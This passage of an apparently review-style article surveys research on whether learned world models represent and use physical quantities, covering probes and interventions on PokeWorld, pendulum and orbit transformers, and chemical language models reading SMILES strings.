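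Wan therefore relies on the deleted directions, but perhaps not because they encode the positions of objects. Jain and Wu removed them from background tokens too, which may have destroyed more general information about where each patch belongs in the picture. A more specific test would shift an object's decoded position and check whether the object moves by the right amount in the output.

A model can forecast motion poorly even when objects' positions can be decoded from it. When Wan continued scenes from the first frame and a short description of the motion, its objects were off by an average of 2.64 times the distance they travelled in the simulation. Part of this error comes from the software that located the objects in Wan's videos, and a continuation that differs from the simulation can still be physically possible. Further training reduced the average error to 2.11, but Jain and Wu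 chose the best saved version using the same 100 scenes they report results on.

### Testing the same model for decodability and use

Tan and colleagues built their main experiment around quantities that no image shows. In their simulated environment, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes an object around a flat arena. Three parameters change from one episode to the next while the object looks the same:

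- **Mass** determines how much a push changes the object's speed.
- **Drag**, written γ, determines how fast a gliding object slows down, according to |v(t)| = |v(0)|·exp(−γt). After 0.8 seconds, the object keeps 67% of its speed at the lowest drag used (0.5) and 4% at the highest (4).
- **Contact stiffness** determines how high and how short the peak of force on the finger is. It hardly affects the object's motion.

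Tan and colleagues trained small latent world models, networks that turn each observation into a hidden state and learn to predict later hidden states from earlier ones and the robot's actions. Some versions received only images, while others also received the finger's motion and the readings of a touch sensor. Some also had to predict those readings. After training, they froze each model and fitted a linear probe for each parameter. For reference, they trained a separate network to estimate the parameters directly from the observations. The table gives the R² during episodes of contact.

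| Input | Prediction target | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Hidden states | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | Hidden states | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Hidden states, touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | Hidden states, finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Images, finger motion, touch (reference network) | The parameter itself | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

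The probe can read stiffness from a model that must predict touch readings, even if the model never receives them, but not from one that receives them without having to predict them. How heavily training weights touch prediction also matters. In single training runs of the model that predicts touch without receiving it, the R² for stiffness fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00 as Tan and colleagues reduced the weight of contact moments in the touch loss from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0.

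Their explanation is that training favours a parameter only if knowing it improves the predictions. Stiffness barely changes future images but strongly changes future touch. The same reasoning explains why models that predict further ahead carry more information about velocity. An object's velocity makes little difference to the next image, 0.05 seconds later, but a large difference to the image 16 steps later. In one comparison of image-only models, predicting 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead instead of only 1 raised the R² for velocity from 0.30 to 0.64.

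Training can also make information in a network's input harder to decode. In the experiment with the real robot, the force reading remained decodable only when the network had to predict force. When the network received the same reading but predicted only hidden states, the R² for decoding force fell from 0.91 before training to −0.16 after it.

The reference network can help show whether a score is low because the observations don't reveal the parameter, in which case nobody should expect to find it in the hidden state. But a model can score higher than the reference. Given only the actions and the object's path as extracted from the images, the reference network had an R² of −0.03 for stiffness, while the third model in the table reached 0.43 from images and actions. Training to predict touch had apparently led that model to use evidence that the reference network missed.

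### When the two tests disagree

The second test measures whether the model's forecasts depend on a parameter in the same way as the simulator's outcomes. Suppose a pushed object in the simulator moves 10 cm less for each unit increase in log-mass. If the model's forecast decreases by only 2 cm, the ratio of the model's slope to the simulator's is 0.2. A ratio of 1 means the forecast depends on mass correctly, 0 means it doesn't depend on mass, and a negative ratio means it changes in the wrong direction. Tan and colleagues control for the object's state and the other parameters when they estimate the slopes.

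They compared three models that also received the object's position and velocity. The first had the usual targets. The second had extra targets designed to make the parameters easy to read, such as the change in log speed during a glide, which is proportional to drag. The third received the true parameters as input. For mass and stiffness, the ratio refers to the difference between the outcomes of two actions, such as pushing and applying no force, and for drag, to how far the object glides after the finger lets go.

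| | Usual targets: probe R² | Ratio | Extra targets: probe R² | Ratio | True parameters: probe R² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Stiffness | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Drag | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

R² and a slope ratio measure different things, so a gap between them means little by itself. The changes between models are more informative. The extra targets made drag much more decodable but hardly affected the forecasts. They also made mass more decodable, but forecasts of a push's effect became no more accurate. For stiffness, the two tests agree fairly well because the models already had to predict the peak force.

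Probe readings and forecasts disagreed most clearly on pure glides, in which nothing touches the object. A probe read drag almost perfectly from the hidden states of the model with extra targets, but the model forecast longer glides when drag was higher, even though higher drag shortens them.

There is also a less clear case in the other direction, where the probe read drag poorly but the model's forecasts accounted for it. In the model that received and predicted all the sensor readings, the probe for drag reached only 0.12 during contact, yet the glides it forecast shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate (a ratio of 1.04). The case is less clear because these results come from different kinds of motion. During glides, the probe did far better, although still well below the reference network's 0.99.

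Tan and colleagues then investigated why decodable mass was not improving the forecasts. They froze the model that had been trained with extra targets and trained new output layers on its hidden states. When they trained these layers to predict future hidden states, as before, the squared error in the effect of a push was 34% of the total squared effect. When they trained them to predict the effect itself, the error fell to 19%. The hidden states held the necessary information, but the usual training objective had not taught the output layers to use it. This is similar to the code models in which a probe could read an answer before the later layers could use it.

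The same change also reduced the error to 19% for the model with the usual targets, but that model's ratio for mass was only 0.06, compared with 0.60 for the model with extra targets. The two forecasters were equally accurate on average, but only the one with extra targets depended much on mass. Measuring forecast accuracy therefore doesn't replace testing how the forecast changes with the quantity.

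### Conserved quantities

A conserved quantity keeps the same value as a system moves. For a frictionless pendulum of unit mass and length, the energy is

H = ½ω² − g·cos θ,

where θ is the angle, ω the angular velocity and g the acceleration due to gravity. It might seem that a network has to represent the energy to predict the motion, but the next state after a short time Δt is approximately

θ′ = θ + ω·Δt and ω′ = ω − g·sin θ·Δt,

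and neither formula contains H. For a network that receives θ and ω, energy is thus both computable from the input and unnecessary for the prediction.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a small network to predict the pendulum's next state and recovered its energy with a linear probe at an R² of 1.00. To test for use, they took the hidden states h and h′ of two different pendulum states and copied the second one's energy component into the first:

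h_new = h + û(û·h′ − û·h),

where û is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. If the components along û are 2 for h and 5 for h′, the edit adds 3 units in that direction. They repeated this for many pairs and calculated the correlation between the change in the network's output and the difference in energy. It was −0.01. They conclude that the network represents energy without using it.

Poseidon-B, a pretrained model of fluid flow with 158 million parameters, showed a similar result. A probe recovered kinetic energy with an R² of 0.92, but edits to kinetic energy correlated at only 0.06 with the model's prediction.

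These near-zero correlations are plausible, but they could have other explanations. A pendulum with more energy passes a given angle faster in either direction. If the output measure is angular velocity, the edit should raise it for swings in one direction and lower it for swings in the other, so the correlation could average out to zero even in a network that used energy. Calculating the energy of the predicted next state would avoid this problem.

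The edit can also leave other copies of the same information unchanged. Liao and Cao trained other networks to output an energy-related quantity, a task that requires information about energy. As they widened the hidden layer from 16 to 64 units, the probe's R² stayed at 0.98, but the correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.19. So a network may use a quantity even if it responds weakly to an edit along one direction. For the pendulum's next-state network, they also replaced subspaces of 5 and 16 dimensions, which had no more effect than replacing random ones. This makes their conclusion more convincing in that case.

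Their more ambitious claim is that the network uses the same representation when the objective rewards it. They attached a new output layer to the pendulum network's frozen hidden states and trained it to predict the largest angle the pendulum reaches, which depends on its energy. The correlation rose to 0.97, or to 0.17 with a more conservative estimate. But they had trained the new layer to extract energy from those hidden states, so its response to the energy direction isn't evidence about the original network's forecasts. They also report a correlation of −1.02, which is impossible, so the exact values deserve some caution.

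In Liao and Cao's wave simulation, the network trained to predict the next state yielded an R² of only 0.13 for energy, although they also describe their quantities as decodable in every system. Their higher figure, 0.99, came from a network trained to predict an energy-related target. The next-state network therefore hardly represents energy, which fits the PokeWorld finding that prediction targets affect what a probe can recover.

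In a final experiment, Liao and Cao compared twelve models on a task with a misleading shortcut. A probe recovered the relevant quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00. Six models relied on the shortcut and were right 14% of the time when it stopped working, while the other six were always right. The measure of use separated the two groups. Liao and Cao report a correlation of 0.97 between that measure and accuracy, but because the groups are so different, the correlation reflects little more than the difference between them.

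### Good hidden states and bad forecasts

A probe on the current hidden state tests only the part of a model that interprets observations. The part that predicts what happens next can still be wrong. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) showed this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* using CartPole, a simulated cart that has to swing up and balance a pole. They used the true state itself as the hidden state, so a probe had an R² of 1 by construction, and added random errors to the predicted transitions. The probe's R² stayed at 1 while the controller's performance fell.

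To measure the error that the probe misses, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider start a model from an observed state and let it predict its own hidden states for H steps without further observations. They then compare the result with the hidden state that the model computes from the real observations at step H. The R² between the two is the "latent rollout consistency". This measure has to be used with a probe, because a model that discards most of the information about its surroundings can have hidden states that are easy to predict. A low value also doesn't show whether the encoder or the transitions are at fault. When they kept the transitions exact and added errors to the encoder instead, the consistency collapsed while the probes' scores remained high.

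Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider applied these tests to three latent world models, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three simple control tasks. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards with very low consistency. When the models worked from images of CartPole, their predictions diverged from the true path within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Probes recovered positions with errors mostly between 0% and 7% of those of a probe trained on shuffled labels. For velocities the range was 3% to 22%, and models that worked from images did worse than those that received the true state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider consider poor velocity estimates one of the main causes of the bad forecasts.

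### A test for language models

Of these experiments, only the one by Song and colleagues used a language model, and it included no intervention. The others suggest how to run a fuller test. Suppose we tell a language model that a push of 6 newton-seconds sped up a block on frictionless ice by 2 metres per second, and ask how much a push of 9 newton-seconds would speed it up. The change in speed is the push divided by the mass, so the block has a mass of 3 kg and the answer is 3 metres per second.

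1. **Choose a hidden quantity.** The prompt never states the mass. Researchers should vary the pushes and masses independently, so that neither the push nor the change in speed reveals the mass by itself. They should also check that the model answers such questions well.
2. **Fit the probe.** They train it to predict the mass from the hidden state just before the answer, and test it on new combinations of pushes and masses.
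3. **Compare it with a probe on the raw input.** They fit the same kind of probe to the numbers in the prompt, and another to the hidden states of an untrained network. The form of the numbers matters. The logarithm of the mass is the logarithm of the push minus that of the change in speed, so even a linear probe can work out the mass if it receives logarithms.
4. **Change the quantity and measure the forecast.** If the first push had produced 4 metres per second instead of 2, the mass would be 1.5 kg and the answer 6 metres per second. The researchers first make this change in the prompt. Then they restore the original prompt and edit the hidden state until the probe outputs 1.5 kg instead of 3. If the model uses what the probe reads, its answer should move from 3 towards 6, and random edits of the same size should not have this effect.

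The edit might fail because the mass is also stored at other tokens or in other directions, or because the model doesn't need the mass. The second push is one and a half times the first, so the model can multiply 2 by 1.5 and get 3 without dividing a push by a change in speed to find the mass. The mass might then still be decodable, like the pendulum's energy, but play no part in the answer. To rule out this shortcut, researchers could ask what happens when the block hits another block of known mass and sticks to it, because scaling the first push does not give that answer.

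## Whether accurate prediction of motion brings the physical law with it

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation, which can also be used to calculate other quantities, such as how strongly the sun pulls on each planet. A simulator can compute both the positions and the pull, so planetary motion is a good place to check whether a model that predicts one correctly also predicts the other. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly, and concluded that it had not learned Newtonian mechanics. Two papers from February 2026 dispute their interpretation, one by changing the model and the other by changing the test.

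### Judging a model by how it learns a new task

Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe tests how a model generalises from a few new examples. Unlike the probes discussed so far, it doesn't read hidden states. Many rules can fit a small set of examples, and a model's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of those rules rather than others. A model that has learned to track a system's state should tend to settle on rules that depend on that state.

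To run the test, researchers choose a world model, which here means a rule that assigns a state to every input. They make up a small dataset in which the output depends only on the state, fine-tune a copy of the model on it, and record the copy's predictions for other inputs. They repeat this with many made-up datasets, because several extrapolations from any one dataset may be legitimate. When there are finitely many states and every output is 0 or 1, two numbers summarise the result:

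- **Respecting state** is the probability that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction.
- **Distinguishing state** is 1 minus the probability that two inputs in different states get the same prediction.

Suppose an agent starts at position 1 on a line with only two positions. R moves it right, L moves it left and S leaves it in place. The sequences S and RL both end at position 1, while R and RLR end at position 2. Each dataset assigns a label to each position, and the two labels may be the same. The learner is given the labels for S and R and must predict the labels for RL and RLR. The table compares a learner that tracks the position with one that only checks whether the sequence contains an R, listing their predictions in the order S, RL, R, RLR.

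| Labels of positions 1 and 2 | Tracks the position | Checks for an R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The learner that tracks the position always gives S and RL the same label, and does the same for R and RLR, so it scores 1 for respecting state. Its predictions for different positions agree in two of the four datasets, so it scores 0.5 for distinguishing state. A perfect learner can't do better here, because random labels coincide half the time. For the other learner, S and RL agree in only two datasets, while R and RLR always agree, so it scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 for respecting state. It always gives RL the same label as R and RLR, although RL ends at a different position, so it scores only 0.25 for distinguishing state. The test needs both scores because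 a learner that always answered 0 would score 1 for respecting state and 0 for distinguishing it. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

On a line with five positions, a pretrained transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, although its top prediction was always a legal move. On Othello it scored 0.70 and 0.62. The networks were more likely to confuse two boards that allow the same next moves, which suggests that they generalise partly by legal moves instead of by the whole board.

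The Othello scores are hard to interpret because an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, as well as or better than the pretrained one. Yet after both were fine-tuned to predict which player had more discs, the pretrained network was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Pretraining had evidently taught the network something useful about the board that the two scores missed. Still, across network types, better scores went with better transfer, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task.

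### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million planetary systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on them. Each sequence listed the coordinates of a star and its planets at intervals of a week or six months, without their masses or velocities. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the average distance from the earth to the sun), and the transformer predicted the next bins.

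The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A planet often moves little between observations, so repeating its last position would already give an R² of about 0.998, measured against each orbit's mean position. But one step ahead, the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that method's, so it had certainly learned a lot about orbits.

They then made 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the Newtonian state (the relative positions, relative velocities and masses), and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. For these continuous states, they took pairs of inputs and compared the distance between the network's two predictions with the distance between those of an "oracle", a simple learner that received the true state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

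Next they tested whether the network could predict the force itself. They fine-tuned it on the true force vectors for 1% of the observations of our solar system's eight planets and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, although an oracle that averaged the known force vectors of the two most similar states did well.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated two-body systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions for other systems. Newton's law is

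F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). From the oracle's predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But according to their appendix, they fine-tuned one network and drew the five samples at random from one set of test predictions. If so, a single function produced all the predictions, and the formulas differ because no short formula fits that function well. The predictions still don't follow the inverse-square law, but the nonsensical formulas are not evidence that the network switches between laws.

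The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because only the oracle received the masses. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so one can compute its acceleration from the path, but not the force on it. To compensate, Vafa and colleagues included two labelled points from every test system in the training data, which would let a learner work out the missing constant. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both visibly move, and got another wrong formula, F ∝ m₁/exp(r). In the solar-system test, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence was 1, which removes the masses. Missing masses therefore can't explain all of the failures.

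A smaller test used o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each received 450 positions from a two-body system and the force at ten of them, labelled only as "outcomes", and had to predict the other forces. Most of the results across the five systems were poor. The models' training data surely stated Newton's law many times, so the test may show only that they didn't recognise the numbers as forces. Later models may do better.

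### Changing the model to make forces decodable

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the network's design. Each coordinate is divided into 7,000 bins, which the network receives as unrelated symbols, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe on the bins' embeddings (the vectors that represent them) recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that represents space this poorly can't compute distances reliably, let alone forces. This conclusion is too strong, because they probed only the first step of the computation, and the network must represent positions precisely somewhere to predict them accurately.

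To find out when a good map develops, they trained small transformers on waves in one dimension. The error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52·D^(−1.15)·V^(1.33),

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and a network then needs about 2.2 times as much data to make up for it. Increasing the size of the embeddings beyond about eight numbers helped little.

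They then replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. Small errors now accumulated when the network predicted from its own predictions, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network less sensitive to these errors. With a well-chosen amount of noise, it outperformed the networks with bins at every amount of data tested.

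Even then, the network did not represent forces precisely. Liu and colleagues got there only by limiting how much of the past it could see:

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Parameters of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

They call the network with a long history Keplerian, because it appears to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. With two positions, it has to work locally. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

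next = 2·current − previous + a·Δt²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. On a circular orbit of radius 1, with their units and time step of 0.2, a planet might move from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199), but the correct next position is (0.980, 0.199). The difference of 0.04 towards the sun is the effect of the pull, and the network has to supply it.

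The same formula is a reason for caution about the R² of 0.999. If the hidden state contains the previous, current and predicted next positions in linear form, a linear probe can calculate the acceleration as (next − 2·current + previous)/Δt². The score then confirms that the network predicts the bend in the path correctly, but the network needn't have a separate representation of force. Liu and colleagues did not intervene on the force to test whether the network uses it.

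Their remedy also depends on simplifying the data by giving every star the same mass, so that the planet's position alone determines its acceleration. In the original data, star masses vary from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's. Two positions are enough to calculate the planet's velocity but not how strongly a star of unknown mass pulls on it, so a network limited to two positions could not predict those orbits accurately.

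The original bins also make the force hard to detect. At the earth's distance from the sun, the sun's gravity shifts a planet about 0.0145 AU from straight-line motion over a one-week step, which is roughly the width of one bin (0.0143 AU). At Jupiter's distance the shift is 27 times smaller, so rounding hides it in any single step. Fitting a curve to many past positions is a sensible way to cope with this.

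In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, networks given longer histories made smaller errors, but their hidden states revealed less about the force. This isn't surprising, since a planet's motion can be predicted from its ellipse, its position on the ellipse and the star's mass without calculating the force, just as the pendulum network could predict the next state without using energy. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

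### Freezing the model before measuring it

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to testing a network by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning changes the network, so a failure afterwards might mean either that the network never represented the force or that fine-tuning destroyed the representation. They recommend freezing the network and fitting one linear probe for all time steps, because a weak probe has little capacity to solve the problem by itself. They then test the probe on systems outside the range of the training data.

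They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several methods on 50 test sets:

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Nonlinear probe on the frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

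The gap between 0.45 and 0.91 is good evidence that the network had done much of the computation needed to find the force. The exact figure probably overstates the result a little, because Internò and colleagues chose the layer by its performance on the same test sets.

The results for the solar system were less consistent. For Venus, the frozen probe's correlation fell to about 0.4, and for Uranus its average error was about 70%. The fine-tuned network did far worse on Jupiter, with a correlation of about −0.9, as if the sun were pushing the planet away.

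They compared the network before and after fine-tuning. The weights had changed most in the deeper layers, whose hidden states no longer resembled the originals. Among the units that changed most, the strongest correlations with speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass hardly changed. They call this erasure, but a drop of 0.15 is more like a partial loss.

They propose narrow training data as the cause, because every example in the fine-tuning set came from a star of one solar mass. This explanation fits the solar-system test, which had only eight orbits around one star. It doesn't account for the wrong force laws, because Vafa and colleagues describe fine-tuning on thousands of systems with varied masses in that test. The narrow data also weakens the comparison in the table. Internò and colleagues fitted the frozen probe to examples from the varied pretraining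 data, so the two methods differed in their data as well as in whether the network could change. A fairer test would fine-tune the network on the same varied examples as the probe.

Their symbolic regression also falls short, finding only a trace of the inverse-square law. The best formula from the frozen probe contains the term 0.1/r², but also a nested sine term that they treat as noise. In another candidate, F ≈ 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance.

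They also offer a mathematical argument for linear probes. It bounds the probe's error by a sum of the form

C₁ε + C₂K²·Var(x) + a small term,

where ε is the network's own prediction error, K measures how nonlinear the quantity is, and Var(x) is the variance of the state. If the network predicts well and the quantity is nearly linear, a linear probe should succeed. But the bound does not tell us what to conclude when the probe fails. Gravity is strongly nonlinear close to a star, so the bound may be loose there even if ε is tiny. The derivation also assumes that the network predicts by adding a displacement to the current state, while the original orbit network chooses among bins.

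Simulations of gases around stars gave further evidence that fine-tuning is an unreliable test, this time because it overstated what a network already represented. In a supernova simulation, none of the networks predicted the next state well, and linear probes for internal energy reached correlations of only about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently by teaching the network the task from the labels. So neither success nor failure after fine-tuning shows whether the original network represented the quantity.

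However, fine-tuning did little damage in a simulation of a turbulent gas layer, where the correlation was 0.81, against 0.83 for the frozen probe. This simulation is a weak test of either method, because the energy is 1.5 times the pressure summed over the volume and the network received the pressure as input. A linear probe on the raw fields scored only 0.32, but it had to learn a separate weight for every location. The probe on the frozen network used the same weights everywhere, which makes a sum much easier to learn.

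### What the network holds and what it uses

The three papers contradict one another less than their conclusions suggest. Vafa and colleagues chose a test based on learning because many quantities may be decodable from a network, and an ordinary probe can't show which of them the network relies on. They did not claim that no probe could read the force. The correlation of 0.91 in one reply corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, not far from the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found with long histories. Both replies therefore support the claim that a network trained on orbits carries approximate information about the force. Their results are also compatible with the network's failure to generalise from a few force labels, because many features in its hidden states might fit those labels equally well, and fine-tuning may select the wrong ones.

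Research on street maps shows how such a disagreement can be resolved. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan and found that the street map implied by the networks' routes was incoherent. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined one of these networks and could decode 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the taxi's encoded position to one next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network then made the right final move in at least one case, which shows that the network uses the map.

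One of the original taxi tests, which resembles the test for respecting state, checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection. The network failed on 94 of the 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, although they decoded the correct intersection after both routes in every pair. The failures arose later, on unusually long or unlikely routes, where the signal for the taxi's position became weak and other intersections interfered with it. The network therefore could not navigate reliably despite having a good map, but strengthening the signal made illegal moves much less likely.

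No one has reported comparable edits for force in the orbit networks. In the closest newer work, *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of about the same size on two-body systems. They measured separately how well the networks forecast orbits, how well they learned forces from 25 labels per orbit, and whether the learned forces carried over to changed orbits. Training a network to also predict angular momentum improved its forecasts, even though the network did not use that output when forecasting. But the researchers warn that a better readout of a physical quantity does not automatically make long forecasts more reliable.

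All the orbit networks are small and learned only from coordinates. A language model can also learn Newton's law from textbooks, so these results don't establish how it would represent or use the law. The orbit studies still lack the kind of editing experiment proposed for the block on ice. If researchers doubled the encoded pull in a frozen network, the planet in the circular orbit described above should end up another 0.04 closer to the sun.

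## Chemistry, where the calculated answer is itself only sometimes right

The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law exactly, so the program that moved them also gave the correct force. A chemistry program can count a molecule's atoms exactly, but it can only estimate how well the substance dissolves, and checking the estimate requires measuring the real substance. A probe fitted to these estimates may therefore learn their errors too.

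### Molecules as text

Most chemical language models read molecules in SMILES, a notation that David Weininger introduced in 1988. Letters stand for atoms, and a program writes them down as it moves through the molecule from one atom to the next. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is written `CCO`, which means a carbon bonded to a second carbon, which is bonded to an oxygen. SMILES usually leaves out the hydrogens because the other atoms determine their number. Carbon normally forms four bonds and oxygen two, so ethanol has six hydrogens.

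Larger molecules need more symbols. Aspirin is `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`, which uses these rules:

- `=` marks a double bond, and `#` would mark a triple one.
- Parentheses enclose a side branch, so `C(=O)` is a carbon with a double-bonded oxygen attached.
- Two matching digits mark the atoms that join to close a ring.
- Lower-case letters mark atoms in an aromatic ring, such as the six-carbon ring of benzene.

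The walk can start at any atom, so `OCC` is also ethanol. To avoid duplicates, chemistry software picks one "canonical" string for each molecule. The order of the letters still matters, because `COC` is a different molecule, dimethyl ether, which is a gas at room temperature.

### How the labels arise

Chemical labels divide more finely than the four grades of answer described earlier.

| Kind of label | Example for ethanol | Main source of error |
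|---|---|---|
| Exact count | Two carbons, one –OH group, a weight of 46.07 | A mistake in the SMILES string |
| Rule-based estimate | Calculated logP of 0.00 | The rule |
| Quantum calculation | Energy needed to excite an electron | The approximate theory and the assumed shape |
| Docking score | Fit to a chosen protein | A simplified scoring formula |
| Laboratory measurement | Measured logP of −0.31 | Method, purity and temperature |

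The order is only a rough ranking. A rule fitted to many measured substances can beat a quantum calculation on similar ones.

Molecular weight is a weighted count of atoms. For ethanol it is 2(12.011) + 6(1.008) + 15.999 = 46.069, the figure in ORNL's *Experimental data for molecule 113*. A probe can get almost all of this from the text. If a molecule contains only carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, and has no rings or double bonds, its weight is

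14.027 × (number of C) + 15.999 × (number of O) + 2.016.

Each ring or double bond removes two hydrogens, which lowers the molecular weight by 2.016. The symbols for rings and double bonds are in the string too, so a linear probe that receives only token counts can calculate the weight of aspirin correctly. So a high score for weight is very weak evidence that a model has learned any chemistry.

LogP describes how a substance divides itself between octanol, an oily liquid, and water. P is the concentration in octanol divided by the concentration in water, and logP is its base-10 logarithm. Drug designers use it to judge how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. The Wildman–Crippen method, which the free software RDKit uses, estimates logP by adding a contribution for each atom that depends on the atom's neighbours. For ethanol the sum is:

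| Atom | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Carbon at the end | 0.1441 |
| Carbon next to the oxygen | −0.2035 |
| Oxygen | −0.2893 |
| Five hydrogens on carbon | 5 × 0.1230 = 0.6150 |
| Hydrogen on oxygen | −0.2677 |
| Total | −0.0014 |

The Wildman–Crippen formula therefore predicts that ethanol is equally concentrated in the two liquids. The data repository QsarDB lists a measured logP of −0.31, which means ethanol is only about half as concentrated in octanol as in water. A probe that outputs 0.00 for ethanol matches the formula exactly but overstates the measured ratio of concentrations by a factor of about two.

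Measurements can be wrong as well. Those for ethanol agree fairly closely (the Hungarian site ENFO gives −0.35), but Baum's *Octanol Water Partition Coefficient* reports that published values for a single chemical can differ by 0.4 to 3.5 units. Some numbers labelled as measurements are hard to interpret. For example, QsarDB gives an "experimental" solubility in water of about 12.6 moles per litre for ethanol, which mixes with water in any proportion and so has no solubility limit.

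Quantum calculations start from the equations that govern electrons. Solving these exactly takes far too much computation for most molecules, so chemists approximate. The most common approach, density functional theory, computes a molecule's energy from the density of its electrons, using a formula called a functional. Nobody knows the exact functional, so programs include many approximate ones, and two of them can give different energies for the same molecule.

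The compute required also limits which molecules get quantum labels. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) lists several widely used datasets. One contains 21,747 molecules with excitation energies from an approximate quantum method called CC2, and their SMILES strings average 13 tokens. Another contains 4,200 molecules with measured lipophilicity (the tendency to dissolve in fat), and their strings average 45 tokens. Good results on the first set would be weak evidence that a method works on molecules as large as those in the second.

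A docking program tries a molecule in many positions in a protein's pocket and scores each position with a simplified formula for the forces between them. Researchers use each molecule's best score to choose which molecules to test in a laboratory. The score is a rough guide to how strongly a molecule binds, and an even rougher guide to whether it works as a drug.

### What the spelling gives away

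Substructures have exact labels, so they are useful for measuring how much a probe gets from the text alone. Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026), in *Probing Chemical Language Models*, tested 78 of them, including rings, acids and alcohols, on eight pretrained chemical models and six untrained networks. They used RDKit to label which molecules contained each substructure. They drew three random samples, each with 100,000 training and 20,000 test molecules, and used the same samples for every substructure. For each substructure, they discarded some training molecules to even out the numbers with and without it, then fitted a linear classifier at every layer to the hidden state of a special token that stands for the whole molecule.

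The untrained networks already encoded rings well in the first layer. Karnysheva and colleagues attribute this to spelling, since aromatic rings are written with lower-case letters and a probe only has to detect those. For aromatic and aliphatic rings, pretraining even slightly lowered the scores in the upper layers of most models.

Other substructures need more context. A carboxylic acid ends in `C(=O)O`, but an ester such as `CC(=O)OC` contains the same characters followed by another carbon. To tell them apart, a probe needs information about what the last oxygen is attached to. Pretraining substantially improved every model's scores for carboxylic acids, phenols, amides and ketones, which is better evidence that the models had learned something about structure.

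Karnysheva and colleagues describe some substructures as "unlearned" because probes for them became less accurate after pretraining. In every model these included aromatic nitrogen and the rings thiophene, furan and thiazole, all of which are easy to spot in the text from a lower-case `n`, `s` or `o`. The upper layers of most models also lost information about halogens, which have symbols of their own. The pretrained models may no longer encode which symbols appear in the string, in which case the drop in accuracy doesn't mean that they encode less about the chemistry of thiophene.

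### Properties at different model sizes

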